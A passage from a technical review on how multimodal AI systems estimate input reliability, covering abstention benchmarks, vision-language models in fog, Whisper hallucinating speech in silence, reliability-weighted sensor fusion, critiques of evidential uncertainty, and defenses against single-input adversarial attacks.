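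The annotation rules justify this because annotators counted support for the answer options, not for the objects. They identified the object in each modality and used an answer key to find the matching option. If one option had more support than any other, it became the correct answer. In the example, if the options include the right answer for cars but not for bells or rain, the answer for cars wins by one vote to none. An appendix gives a stricter rule, under which annotators abstain if the modalities point to different objects and the evidence conflicts. Applied literally, that rule would require abstention in nearly all of these cases.

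The labels don't fit the counting rule well either. Suppose the three wrong options belong to three of the other 26 objects, and the replacements are random. With two modalities replaced, at least one replacement should match a wrong option about 22% of the time, giving that option at least as much support as the correct one. Annotators abstained in only 1.2% of these two-replacement cases. With all three replaced, about 31% of cases should have some support for a wrong option, yet annotators abstained in 97.6%. Unless the researchers chose replacements that avoided the options, the annotators seem to have followed a simpler rule, which was to answer if any input still showed the original object. A model can't follow that rule because it isn't told which object was the original.

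Gemini 2.5's 20% abstention rate when two inputs are replaced is therefore not clearly too high. The low abstention rates when all three are replaced are better evidence of a fault, because the original object no longer appears in any input and both rules usually favor abstaining.

Much of the models' accuracy also depends on the multiple-choice format. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two versions of Qwen3-Omni, accuracy fell from about 90% to 66% with no inputs replaced, and from about 66% to 6% with two replaced. Without options that rule out the bells and the rain, nothing indicates that the question is about the car. An open answer pointing out that the inputs disagree would be sensible, but the scoring usually counts it as an error.

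OMD-Bench tests conflicting inputs rather than noisy ones. A video of the wrong object can be sharp, so even a perfect estimate of blur or static would not help. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not carry over to the leading models of 2026.

### Reliance on text

The benchmark is more informative about which input a model follows. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy fell from 90.0% with nothing replaced to 89.3% when the sound was wrong, 83.9% when the video was wrong, and 70.5% when the text was wrong. In one example, Gemini 2.5 was given the correct video and sound of a car but a passage about bells. It ignored the video and sound and answered that the car came from Italy, because it associated the passage with medieval bell foundries.

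People found the modalities about equally easy to recognize, so the models don't rely on text simply because it is more informative. But the passages are longer and richer than a label such as "car", and Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that the passages may contain extra cues. GPT-4o-mini also received the sound only as a written description, because it can't process audio directly.

A further claim, that sound misleads most of the models, is weaker than it looks. It is based on Shapley values, which average the change in accuracy from restoring a replaced modality over all combinations of the others. Sound had a negative value in seven of the ten models. For Gemini 2.0 the value was −0.24, and almost all of it comes from one comparison. The model was correct in 81.8% of cases when every modality was replaced, but in only 10.2% when the sound alone was intact.

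The correct response changes from abstaining to answering between those two conditions. A model that ignored the sound and abstained in both would get a strongly negative value, even though the sound had not misled it. This is mostly what happened, since Gemini 2.0's average rates imply that it abstained in roughly three-quarters or more of the cases with only the sound intact.

### Step-by-step reasoning

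Asking the models to reason in writing before answering made most of them more accurate on intact inputs, but often less likely to abstain. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on intact inputs rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. With two inputs replaced, its abstention rate fell from 43.8% to 24.2%, which is an improvement according to the labels. But with all three replaced, its abstention rate also fell, from 81.4% to 50.8%. For Qwen3-Omni Thinking, that rate rose from 61.0% to 69.0%.

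Al Nazi and colleagues report that reasoning improved the calibration of abstention for eight of the ten models. They measure calibration as the average gap between a model's abstention rate and the human rate across the four levels of replacement. For Gemini 2.0, reasoning reduced this average from 21.1 to 19.5 points because the model abstained less where people answered. But where people nearly always abstained, the gap grew from 16 to 47 points. A designer worried mainly about answers based on bad inputs would consider the model much worse with reasoning.

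Reasoning also made confidence less useful. Of the eight models whose confidence the researchers could measure, six stayed at or near 100% confident when they reasoned, no matter what had been replaced. This is probably because the written reasoning already contains an answer by the time the model picks an option. The probability of the final letter then measures its agreement with the reasoning rather than how well the inputs support that reasoning.

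### Photographs in fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested corruption in the sense of distortion, and in physical units. They added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, to identify an object inside a red box from four options. The fog's strength is its visibility range V, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. An object z meters away keeps a fraction of its light equal to

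t = exp(−3.912 × z/V)

At a visibility of 62.5 m, 53% of the light from an object 10 m away reaches the camera. This falls to 8% at a visibility of 15.6 m and to less than 1% at 7.8 m. The visibility figures are approximate because a network estimates the distances from a single photograph.

The smaller Qwen3-VL model was right 99% of the time on clear photographs and 97% at 62.5 m visibility. Accuracy then fell to 74% at 15.6 m, 38% at 7.8 m, and 25% at 3.9 m, which is the rate for guessing. Its confidence hardly changed. At 1.95 m, the average probability of its chosen answer was still 81%, and when asked to state its confidence as a number, it gave 90% on average. Telling the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear didn't help, as its stated confidence at 1.95 m was then 96%.

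Giving the models a fifth option worked much better. The table shows results at a visibility of 7.8 m. "Reason given" means the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Abstained, reason given (%) | Abstained, "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38 | 82 | 85 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41 | 85 | 95 | 88 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31 | 68 | 97 | 85 |
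| Gemma-4-E2B | 36 | 82 | 92 | 91 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28 | 39 | 100 | 99 |

The confidence score rates each of the four answers only relative to the others, like the posteriors of a digit recognizer given only the sound of a door slam. The fifth option lets the model reject all four. For most of the models, the abstention rate rose at about the visibility at which accuracy fell, so these models respond to image quality when a suitable option is available.

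But abstention depends heavily on how the option is worded. When the option was "I don't know", the smaller Qwen3-VL model abstained on only 45% of questions about a blank gray image. SmolVLM2 abstained too often, choosing the option that gave a reason on 96% of clear photographs. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), which tests medical image models with and without an "I don't know" option, cautions that adding the option also changes the prompt and the available answers. A higher abstention rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model understands the image better.

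The form of the question matters even more. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a dog. In thick fog, most of the models answered "no" almost every time, with confidence of about 90% or more, and rarely used the option to abstain. They treated an obscured object as absent. A speech recognizer makes the same mistake when it treats a dead frequency band as silence.

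The five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a standard test set of corrupted photographs, correspond to median visibilities of 110 m down to 55 m. At all five, the models' accuracy stayed within 5 points of its value on clear images, so a designer who tested only those levels would not see the models fail. The models had 2 to 5 billion parameters, though, and larger ones may behave differently. The larger Qwen3-VL model's stated confidence did fall to 61% in the thickest fog.

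### Transcripts of silence

Speech recognizers built like language models have a related problem. Whisper predicts each token of a transcript from both the audio and the text so far. If the audio contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but the text alone still makes some continuations more likely than others, and those probabilities then determine the output.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) were the first outside OpenAI to measure on a large scale how often Whisper, the company's speech-recognition model, transcribes words that nobody spoke. In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 segments of recorded interviews through Whisper, and it invented text in 187 of them (1.4%). One person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and the transcript continued with a recipe. Of those 187 transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up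 illnesses or false claims of authority. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who were silent for long stretches, as often happens in aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke.

The true rate was probably higher, because Koenecke and colleagues found candidates by running each segment through Whisper twice and comparing the transcripts. This method would have missed any invented text that was the same in both.

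Recordings without speech give far higher rates. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. Counting a lone full stop as output raises the rate to 100% for all three. Published rates vary widely with the choice of clips and what counts as invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier rate of 40.3% for the same model on audio without speech.

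General audio models can also report speech that isn't there. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives an example in which several models were asked what the speaker says in a clip of white noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a sentence about a movie, and GPT-4o's audio model reported one about tuition costs. Kimi-Audio answered that it didn't know, and Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly identified white noise. This is a single example, and the question wrongly implies that someone is speaking.

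Invented text is harder to study when the audio contains real speech. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators check seven speech recognizers on 3,611 short clips from companies' earnings calls. Depending on the recognizer, 21.4% to 43.8% of transcripts contained invented or wrongly repeated text. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers deliberately picked clips on which the recognizers disagreed most. They do show that the problem extends beyond Whisper, since three of the seven recognizers came from Nvidia.

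### Teaching a recognizer to stay silent

The simplest remedy is to filter common hallucinations out of the output. Each recognizer's ten most common hallucinations, which included "thank you" and "okay", made up about 55% of those Barański and colleagues found. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of such phrases for use as a filter. But people also say "thank you", and a filter that uses only the text can't distinguish real speech from a hallucination.

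Detectors that use information from inside the recognizer do somewhat better, though not well. The best one that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 flagged 59% of the transcripts that contained invented text, and 54% of its flags were correct.

Another remedy is to train the recognizer on audio without speech, with an empty transcript as the right answer. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on such audio produced words for only 16.7% of silent clips and 9.3% of clips of other sounds. But Zolkepli found that it also abstained when people were speaking. It deleted 58.0% of clips with repeated speech and recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3. On silent clips alone, it would have ranked first among the five recognizers he compared.

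Zolkepli trained Whisper on audio without speech and on synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, improving on both measures. The silence figure is imprecise because it represents one clip out of only 42. On real recordings without a voice, the share for which the model produced words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, which is still far too high.

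In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off Whisper's attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel) one at a time. Three of the 20 heads in the part of the model that produces text accounted for over 75% of the inventions on a collection of city sounds. Retraining only those three on audio without speech removed more than 80% of the inventions and raised the word error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points.

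In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear rule, applied to internal values in the part of Whisper that processes sound, could separate audio that led the model to hallucinate from audio that didn't. Shifting those values cut the hallucination rate of Whisper large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. So the network already contained information about whether the sound was usable, but the part that writes the text made too little use of it.

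*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) describes a recognizer for whispered speech that learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is and passes the estimate to the part that produces the text. On a set of noise recordings, it invented text for 4.5% of files, compared with 25.2% to 35.5% for four other recognizers. The researchers assembled the recordings themselves, so the result needs an independent test.

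A strong language model doesn't necessarily make a speech recognizer insert more words when audio is masked. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365 words when parts of the recordings were masked, while a Qwen3 recognizer with a full language model inserted 1,353. About a third of Whisper's insertions were repetitions, which are easy to spot, compared with only 3% of Qwen3's. Most of Qwen3's other insertions completed a sentence grammatically or substituted other content, so a reader would be less likely to notice them.

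## Why reliability estimates fail and how to test them

Whisper underuses its internal signs that a sound is unusable, whereas a system with an explicit reliability weight always uses that weight, even when it is wrong. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, trained such a system on medical records and then damaged its inputs in ways it had never encountered. One of the reliability weights rose when the noise was worst.

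### A weight that rose with the noise

The system predicts whether a patient has an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and 50 laboratory values. A network for each modality produces estimates of 32 hidden numbers that summarize the patient, with a variance σ² for each. A second small network reads those estimates and variances and gives the modality a reliability weight r between 0 and 1. The system then combines the modalities by precision weighting:

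combined precision = 1 + Σ r/σ²

The 1 is the precision of the prior. A missing modality adds no term to the sum, so the system doesn't have to fill anything in.

Palo and colleagues trained the weights using only the final diagnosis as feedback. Training included missing modalities but no corrupted ones. For the test, they added random noise to the ECG, blurred the X-ray and added noise to it, or mixed the laboratory values with random numbers until nothing of the originals remained. The last row of the table gives the AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

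| | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory weight | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.107 |
| X-ray weight | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.570 |
| ECG weight | 0.447 | 0.396 | 0.357 | 0.513 |
| ECG variance | 5.32 | 5.30 | 4.63 | 3.34 |
| ECG precision after weighting | 0.123 | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.230 |
| AUROC with the ECG corrupted | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.745 |

The laboratory weight changed as intended. The ECG weight fell at first but rose above its value on clean data under severe noise. The ECG's variance fell, so the precision that the ECG contributed nearly doubled, and the combined estimate became more certain as the input got worse.

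The damage to the diagnosis was small. Leaving out the ECG gave an AUROC of 0.728, so even the noisiest ECG was still useful, and this was not catastrophic fusion. A simpler version of the system, trained only on complete records, did worse, with an AUROC under severe ECG noise of 0.695 with reliability weights and 0.712 without them. The weights had helped it slightly on clean records.

The X-ray weight hardly changed, but blurring the X-ray also hardly changed the AUROC, so a constant weight may have been right. With random laboratory values, the AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.769. The real values may not have been helping, or the difference may be due to chance, since results varied by about 0.01 between training runs.

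To find out how much the weights contribute, Palo and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. The most informative results came from a second task, predicting death within 48 hours from 45,036 records with up to four modalities. With modalities missing, plain precision weighting had an average AUROC of 0.786 on validation data. Training with missing inputs raised it to 0.812. Adding a penalty that keeps predictions from incomplete records close to those from complete ones barely changed it (0.810), and then adding reliability weights raised it to 0.825.

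So training with missing inputs brought the larger gain. Once a system had that training, the weights helped only when combined with the penalty. Without the penalty, they lowered the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.810. In a system trained only on complete records, they raised it from 0.786 to 0.788. On the heart task, adding the weights to a system with both the training and the penalty gained only 0.001. These comparisons concern missing inputs, where it is clear exactly which inputs are absent. With corrupted inputs, Flex-MoE, a competing method, was slightly ahead on the mortality task, at 0.859 against 0.856.

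The weights in the table come from a single trained network, and a network from another training run might fail on a different input or not at all. The corruptions were also synthetic, and random noise only roughly resembles the signal from a loose electrode. But this case shows that a learned weight can respond correctly to mild damage and incorrectly to severe damage of the same kind.

### Weights that training leaves undetermined

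Only the ratio r/σ² enters the calculation, so training on the diagnosis can't determine the weight and the variance separately.

This makes the weights misleading when a designer compares modalities. On clean records, dividing the weights by the variances shows that the X-ray contributes more than four times as much precision as the ECG. The weights alone, 0.55 for the X-ray and 0.45 for the ECG, suggest that the system relies on them about equally. Because of the same ambiguity, training runs with equal accuracy can produce quite different weights. The ambiguity doesn't explain the ECG failure, though, because there the ratio itself moved in the wrong direction.

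A designer can remove the ambiguity by fixing every weight at 1 and calibrating the variances against actual errors, or by training the reliability estimate on known amounts of damage. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, using a simulated car with a camera and lidar. They damaged the inputs in 13 ways, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar scan, and recorded the severity of the damage at each point. They then trained the networks to give each point an unreliability score whose logarithm rises in proportion to the damage.

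In test drives, 12 of the 13 kinds of damage raised the average score to at least 3.2 times its clean value. A complete loss of the camera signal multiplied it by 37.5. In the CARLA driving simulator, the system's driving score was 10.5 points higher than that of TransFuser, a standard system, when the camera was damaged, and 13.7 points higher when both sensors were damaged.

The test drives used new routes and sometimes more severe damage, but mostly the same kinds of fault as in training. The results therefore show that supervision works for faults a designer has thought of. They are weaker evidence that it works for new faults, like the one on which the ECG weight failed.

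### Judging an input from the input itself

The reliability network in the medical system receives only the estimates and variances that another network computes from the ECG. If noise leads the other network to produce values typical of an informative ECG, the reliability network can't detect the problem. The falling variance suggests this happened, although Palo and colleagues didn't test the explanation. Noise-based masks fail in music for a similar reason, because they have to separate speech from noise using only the mixture.

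A designer can recognize this failure when the estimate follows the damage up to a point and then reverses direction, or when it doesn't respond at all. In the car, a color shift raised the camera's unreliability score by a factor of only 1.1. Tao and colleagues suggest that the features the network extracts from the image are insensitive to color, so a score computed from them can't reflect the change. The shift was mild on their severity scale, and they didn't determine whether it affected the driving.

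The best remedy is information that doesn't pass through the damaged channel. An ECG machine can measure the contact between electrode and skin directly, independently of the trace. A camera can report dropped frames or a failing power supply. Tao and colleagues propose a simple detector that works on the raw picture for faults like the color shift. They propose an external sensor-health signal for a complete outage, when the input is so unlike anything informative that their map of unreliability no longer shows which regions are usable.

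### Inputs far from the training data

Many neural networks consist largely of units whose output increases linearly once they are active, so a classifier's raw scores can keep growing with distance once an input is far enough from the training data. Suppose the log odds for a class are twice some measurement. An input at 1 then gets a posterior of 0.88, and an input at 10 gets one above 0.99999999. Training examples near 1 determined that factor of two, but none tested whether it holds at 10. A network that outputs reliability weights has the same weakness.

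*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) shows the effect on an underwater robot with a camera and sonar. Alam made the pictures progressively darker, more tinted, hazier and blurrier, and left the sonar unchanged. Alam trained a gate, a small network that sets the weights of the two sensors, either on clear pictures only or on pictures at all five levels of degradation. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class of object, in percent.

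| Degradation | Camera alone | Sonar alone | Fixed fusion | Gate trained on clear pictures | Gate trained on all levels | Sonar's weight in the gate trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 35.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 0.14 |
| Mild | 65.0 | 35.8 | 71.4 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 0.14 |
| Moderate | 61.0 | 35.8 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 0.17 |
| Severe | 49.5 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 50.1 | 64.4 | 0.29 |
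| Extreme | 46.1 | 35.8 | 43.4 | 37.5 | 61.5 | 0.41 |

The gate trained on clear pictures was the most accurate system at moderate degradation, so a designer who stopped testing there would have chosen it. At extreme degradation, it showed catastrophic fusion: it was 8.6 points worse than the camera alone and barely better than the sonar.

Training on all levels prevented the collapse and is the most practical remedy when a designer can anticipate the damage. However, some of the gain may not come from weighting, because the final classifier also learned from murky pictures. Training a camera-only classifier on the same murky pictures would separate the two effects. The numbers are also noisy. When Alam applied only the color change, at its strongest setting, the camera alone scored 73%, compared with 62% on clear pictures.

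The improved gate also trained on the same kinds of degradation used in the test, as did *BioSync* (2026), a system that combines signals from wearable sensors. BioSync's training and testing both replaced a randomly chosen modality with the same kind of random noise, and learned weighting beat simple concatenation of the signals by at most 0.053 on the study's performance score.

### When every source gets worse

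Precision weights stay the same when a shared cause, such as fog, makes all the sources worse by the same factor. Many networks instead compute weights with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each source's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Scores of −1 and −2 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If both scores become ten times worse, falling to −10 and −20, the weights become 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the system relies almost entirely on one very poor source.

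Tao and colleagues use a softmax to divide trust between the camera and the lidar. When they damaged only the lidar, its average attention weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01 and the camera's rose from 0.50 to 0.69, as they should. When they damaged both, the lidar's weight again fell sharply, but the camera's still rose. They attribute this to the lidar's unreliability score covering a wider range than the camera's.

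A weight that measures only relative reliability can't correct this, so the system also needs to estimate its total error. The car's network separately estimates the expected error of its planned path from the combined features and the highest unreliability score in each sensor's map. Using the highest score means that a single badly damaged region can raise the estimate. A vehicle could use this estimate to decide when to slow down.

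### Clean inputs that are wrong and sources that agree

A noise estimate measures scatter, so it misses a constant error, such as the one from a camera knocked one degree out of alignment. According to *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026), sensor failures and drifting alignment lower the scores of leading camera-lidar systems by 5 to 16 points on a measure of how well they label every object and surface in a scene. Such a system can then do worse than one that uses a single working sensor.

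The remedy is to compare sources with one another. The fusion method in *Perception Beyond the Visible* estimates uncertainty from how far the sensors' internal representations diverge, and gives unreliable visual features less weight. The method lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, while a strong competitor lost about 5. It scored 4.5 to 12.6 points higher than other methods when a rotation misaligned the sensors. With only two sources, though, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. To determine that, the system needs a third source, a record of past readings, or knowledge of which sensor tends to fail in this way.

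Values within one source can also contradict each other. In the medical test, each random laboratory value was plausible alone, but the fifty values were unrelated and didn't fit together like those of a real patient. This may be why the weight given to the laboratory values fell so reliably. Someone who corrupts the data deliberately can choose values that are consistent with each other.

Comparing sources doesn't reveal an error they share, because they agree on the wrong answer. Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so the odds that an answer they agree on is right are 81 to 1. If the same fog affects both and they are wrong together 6% of the time, both are right 86% of the time and the odds are only about 14 to 1. A system that multiplies their posteriors would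 report 98.8% confidence when it should report 93.5%.

A designer can detect shared errors by counting how often the sources are wrong together on labeled data. In the example, raising each classifier's odds to the power of 0.6 gives the right confidence when the classifiers agree. The designer should count joint errors separately in clear weather and in fog, because the correlation is likely to be much higher when a common cause such as fog is present. Sources that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, are less likely to share errors.

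### What Dirichlet uncertainty measures

Evidential methods such as trusted multi-view classification use a wide Dirichlet distribution to indicate that the network lacks knowledge, but critics argue that training doesn't give the width this meaning.

If one coin lands heads in 5 of 10 tosses and another in 5,000 of 10,000, the best estimate of the probability of heads is one half for both, but it is much more certain for the second coin. Statisticians call the unpredictability of the next toss aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty about the coin itself epistemic uncertainty. More tosses reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A predictor that represents this uncertainty accurately should give a wide distribution over the probability of heads for the first coin and a narrow one for the second.

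Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that common training losses don't reward this. The training data contain only heads and tails, never the true probability. A typical loss averages the squared error over the predicted distribution. If y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the distribution has mean m and variance v, the average is

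loss = (y − m)² + v

Spreading a prediction over several probabilities adds to the loss, whichever way the coin lands. Splitting it equally between 0.3 and 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.29 per toss, while predicting exactly 0.5 gives 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model toward complete certainty in a single probability, after 10 tosses just as after 10,000.

Developers prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, and they choose its strength, λ. But λ then largely determines the width. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the width on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution). After 10 tosses, the width was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.4 with λ = 0.1 and nearly 10 with λ = 10. The width shrank with more tosses, but it was 8.19 both after 100 tosses with λ = 1 and after 1,000 tosses with λ = 10. The width alone therefore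 doesn't show whether the predictor has seen little data or its developer chose a strong penalty.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reject part of this argument but support the conclusion. They point out that the proofs assign zero entropy to a perfectly certain distribution, when its entropy is minus infinity. This affects the claims about the penalty, since a penalty on low entropy would be infinite for a perfectly certain distribution. It doesn't affect the formula above, which has no penalty.

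They then derive what training aims for under several widely used losses. With K classes and the usual flat prior, the target for each Dirichlet parameter is

αₖ = 1 + P(k | x)/λ

The class probabilities add up to 1, so the parameters add up to K + 1/λ. Evidential methods report K divided by this sum as the uncertainty, which gives K/(K + 1/λ). With three classes, it is 0.03 if λ = 0.01 and 0.23 if λ = 0.1, for every input of the kind seen in training. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples. In experiments, more training data made the networks more accurate but left their reported lack of knowledge almost unchanged. The derivation doesn't cover the related loss used in trusted multi-view classification, so the exact formula may not apply to it.

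Evidential methods often detect unusual inputs well because, as Shen, Ryu and colleagues explain, training drives up the sum of the parameters for familiar inputs, and the sum is often lower for unfamiliar ones. This makes the sum nearly the same as the energy score, which some fusion methods already use to set weights. However, training only on familiar inputs doesn't determine the sum for other inputs, so it can take arbitrary values there. Some versions tie the evidence to how common similar inputs were in the training data, but these showed no clear advantage on real images.

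Defenders of evidential learning mostly concede the theoretical criticisms but argue that the methods are still useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from people's clicks, treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing to a point. Shen, Ryu and colleagues also consider the methods efficient for detecting unusual data.

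A proposed repair is to train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The spread depends on how much the data determine the answer, so it shrinks as data accumulate. This version was among the best at detecting unusual images, including corrupted ones, and at identifying wrong answers. It takes more computation because it requires training all the other networks first.

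*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives a training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing incomplete knowledge. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes "epistemic calibration", a test of whether a model's estimate of its own lack of knowledge is accurate.

A system can decide when to abstain using any score that rises as its answers become less trustworthy, even if that score doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Evidential uncertainty is sometimes such a score. But the criticism does mean that a value such as 0.2 isn't meaningful in itself, and that a threshold chosen for one network can't be carried over to another trained with a different λ.

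### Correcting confidence after the inputs change

A developer can also leave the estimate unchanged and correct the system's output once corrupted inputs arrive. *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026) studies this for systems that combine video and sound. Its method adds a two-part correction to the original model's raw scores. For corrupted modalities, the chosen correction strength was 1, and raising it further usually helped little. For missing modalities, the best strength tested was 0.1. The best balance between the two parts also varied with the type of corruption.

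A correction tuned to one fault may therefore be too strong or too weak for another, so the system has to identify the fault before choosing a correction. These results also measure accuracy, and a system can become more accurate on corrupted inputs and still be badly overconfident. For example, the small vision-language model reported 81% confidence in thick fog when its answers were no better than guesses. To detect overconfidence, a designer has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each type and severity of damage.

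### Testing a reliability estimate

A test should reveal which of these failures a system has. The following procedure needs labeled data and a way to damage the inputs by known amounts.

1. Hold out whole kinds of corruption from training, not just new examples of the same kind. They should differ in form: random noise, missing stretches, a steady offset, and clear material from a different example.
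2. Apply each corruption at several severities, up to complete loss of the signal. Damage each source alone and then all of them together. The ECG weight looked correct until the highest severity, and the fault in the car's softmax appeared only when both sensors were damaged.
3. Plot each source's weight against severity, and also against the loss that the source has when it works alone. Severity isn't the same as harm, as the blurred X-rays show. If the system learns variances too, plot the weight divided by the variance.
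4. Compare the system with equal weights and with each source alone, using networks trained for that source on the same data, including any damaged inputs.
5. Compute oracle weights from the true errors at each severity. They show how much a perfect estimate of reliability could gain. Choosing the best weights for each individual input in hindsight would give too high a ceiling, because it would also reward luck.
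6. Set the threshold for abstaining on clean data and leave it there. Then report coverage and selective risk at every severity.
7. Repeat the test with several training runs.

Suppose a designer tests a camera and a radar that both measure distance. The radar's error always has a standard deviation of 2 m, and the system is given this value. The camera's error grows as fog thickens, and the system estimates its size from the picture. All errors in the table are standard deviations in meters.

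| Camera's true error | Camera's estimated error | Camera's weight | Oracle weight | Combined error | Error with oracle weights | Error with equal weights | Radar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.85 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 4.12 | 1.94 | 4.12 | 2 |

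Through the first three levels, the estimate is somewhat too optimistic but does little harm, since the combined error stays close to the oracle's and below the radar's. At the fourth level, the estimate reverses direction, as the ECG weight did, and the combined error is twice the radar's.

Suppose an answer counts as wrong if it is off by more than 3 m, and the system abstains when it calculates more than a 10% chance of this. In the thickest fog, it calculates a combined error of 1.4 m and a 3% chance of being wrong, so it answers. In fact, 47% of its answers are wrong. With oracle weights and the correct error of 1.94 m, it would calculate a 12% chance and abstain. If the designer had tested only the first three fog levels, the average selective risk would have been under 5%.

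## When an attacker chooses the corruption

A reliability estimate that fails only in the thickest fog does little harm where thick fog is rare. But an attacker can look for the kind of input on which the estimate fails and supply it every time. The average error under natural corruption is then a poor measure of the risk.

Suppose a camera and a radar measure a true distance of 20 m with standard deviations of 1 m and 2 m, and an attacker alters the camera's picture so that the software reads 40 m. With the usual weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined estimate is 36 m. If the change also makes the picture look unusually clear, the system may lower the camera's estimated standard deviation to 0.5 m. The camera's weight then rises to 0.94 and the combined estimate to 38.8 m, so the reweighting increases the harm it was meant to limit. A system that learned its weights from natural damage such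 as blur and grain can make this mistake, because an altered picture needn't contain either.

Fixed weights don't solve the problem. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows that even a linear fusion model isn't guaranteed to withstand noise in one of its sources. In the example, if the camera has any fixed weight above zero, an attacker can move the estimate as far as they want by making the camera reading false enough.

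### One altered input out of three

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked three systems that each took three inputs. They used full knowledge of each system to choose small changes to one input and left the other two intact. The first system recognized actions in kitchen videos from the picture, motion and sound. The second located cars, cyclists and pedestrians from a camera image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from stereo pictures. The third judged from video, voice and words whether a film reviewer's opinion was positive.

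The table shows results for attacks on the picture. The figures are the percentage of correct answers for verbs and opinions, and average precision for cars, which is higher when a model finds more of the cars with fewer false detections.

| Task | Ordinary fusion, no attack | Ordinary fusion, attacked | Learned gate, attacked | Odd-one-out defense, attacked | Two intact inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
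| Verb in kitchen video | 59.0 | 0.1 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| Cars | 93.5 | 14.3 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Reviewer's opinion | 79.8 | 51.2 | 64.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |

Ordinary fusion recognized almost no verbs under attack, although a system with only the two intact inputs recognized 55.8%. This is an extreme case of catastrophic fusion, in which one altered input outweighed two good ones. Averaging the outputs of three separate classifiers still recognized only 0.3% of verbs. The learned gate, which multiplies each input's features by a weight much as a reliability-weighted system does, recovered only part of the loss even after training on attacked inputs.

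Yang and colleagues propose a defense that looks for the input that disagrees with the others. A small network compares the features of all three inputs and produces four probabilities: one for an attack on each input and one for no attack. There are also four small fusion networks, one that uses all the inputs and three that each leave out a different one. The system averages their outputs, using the four probabilities as weights. If the probability of an attack on the picture is 95%, the output of the network that leaves out the picture gets 95% of the weight. The researchers trained and tested the defense using attacks aimed at the defended system itself.

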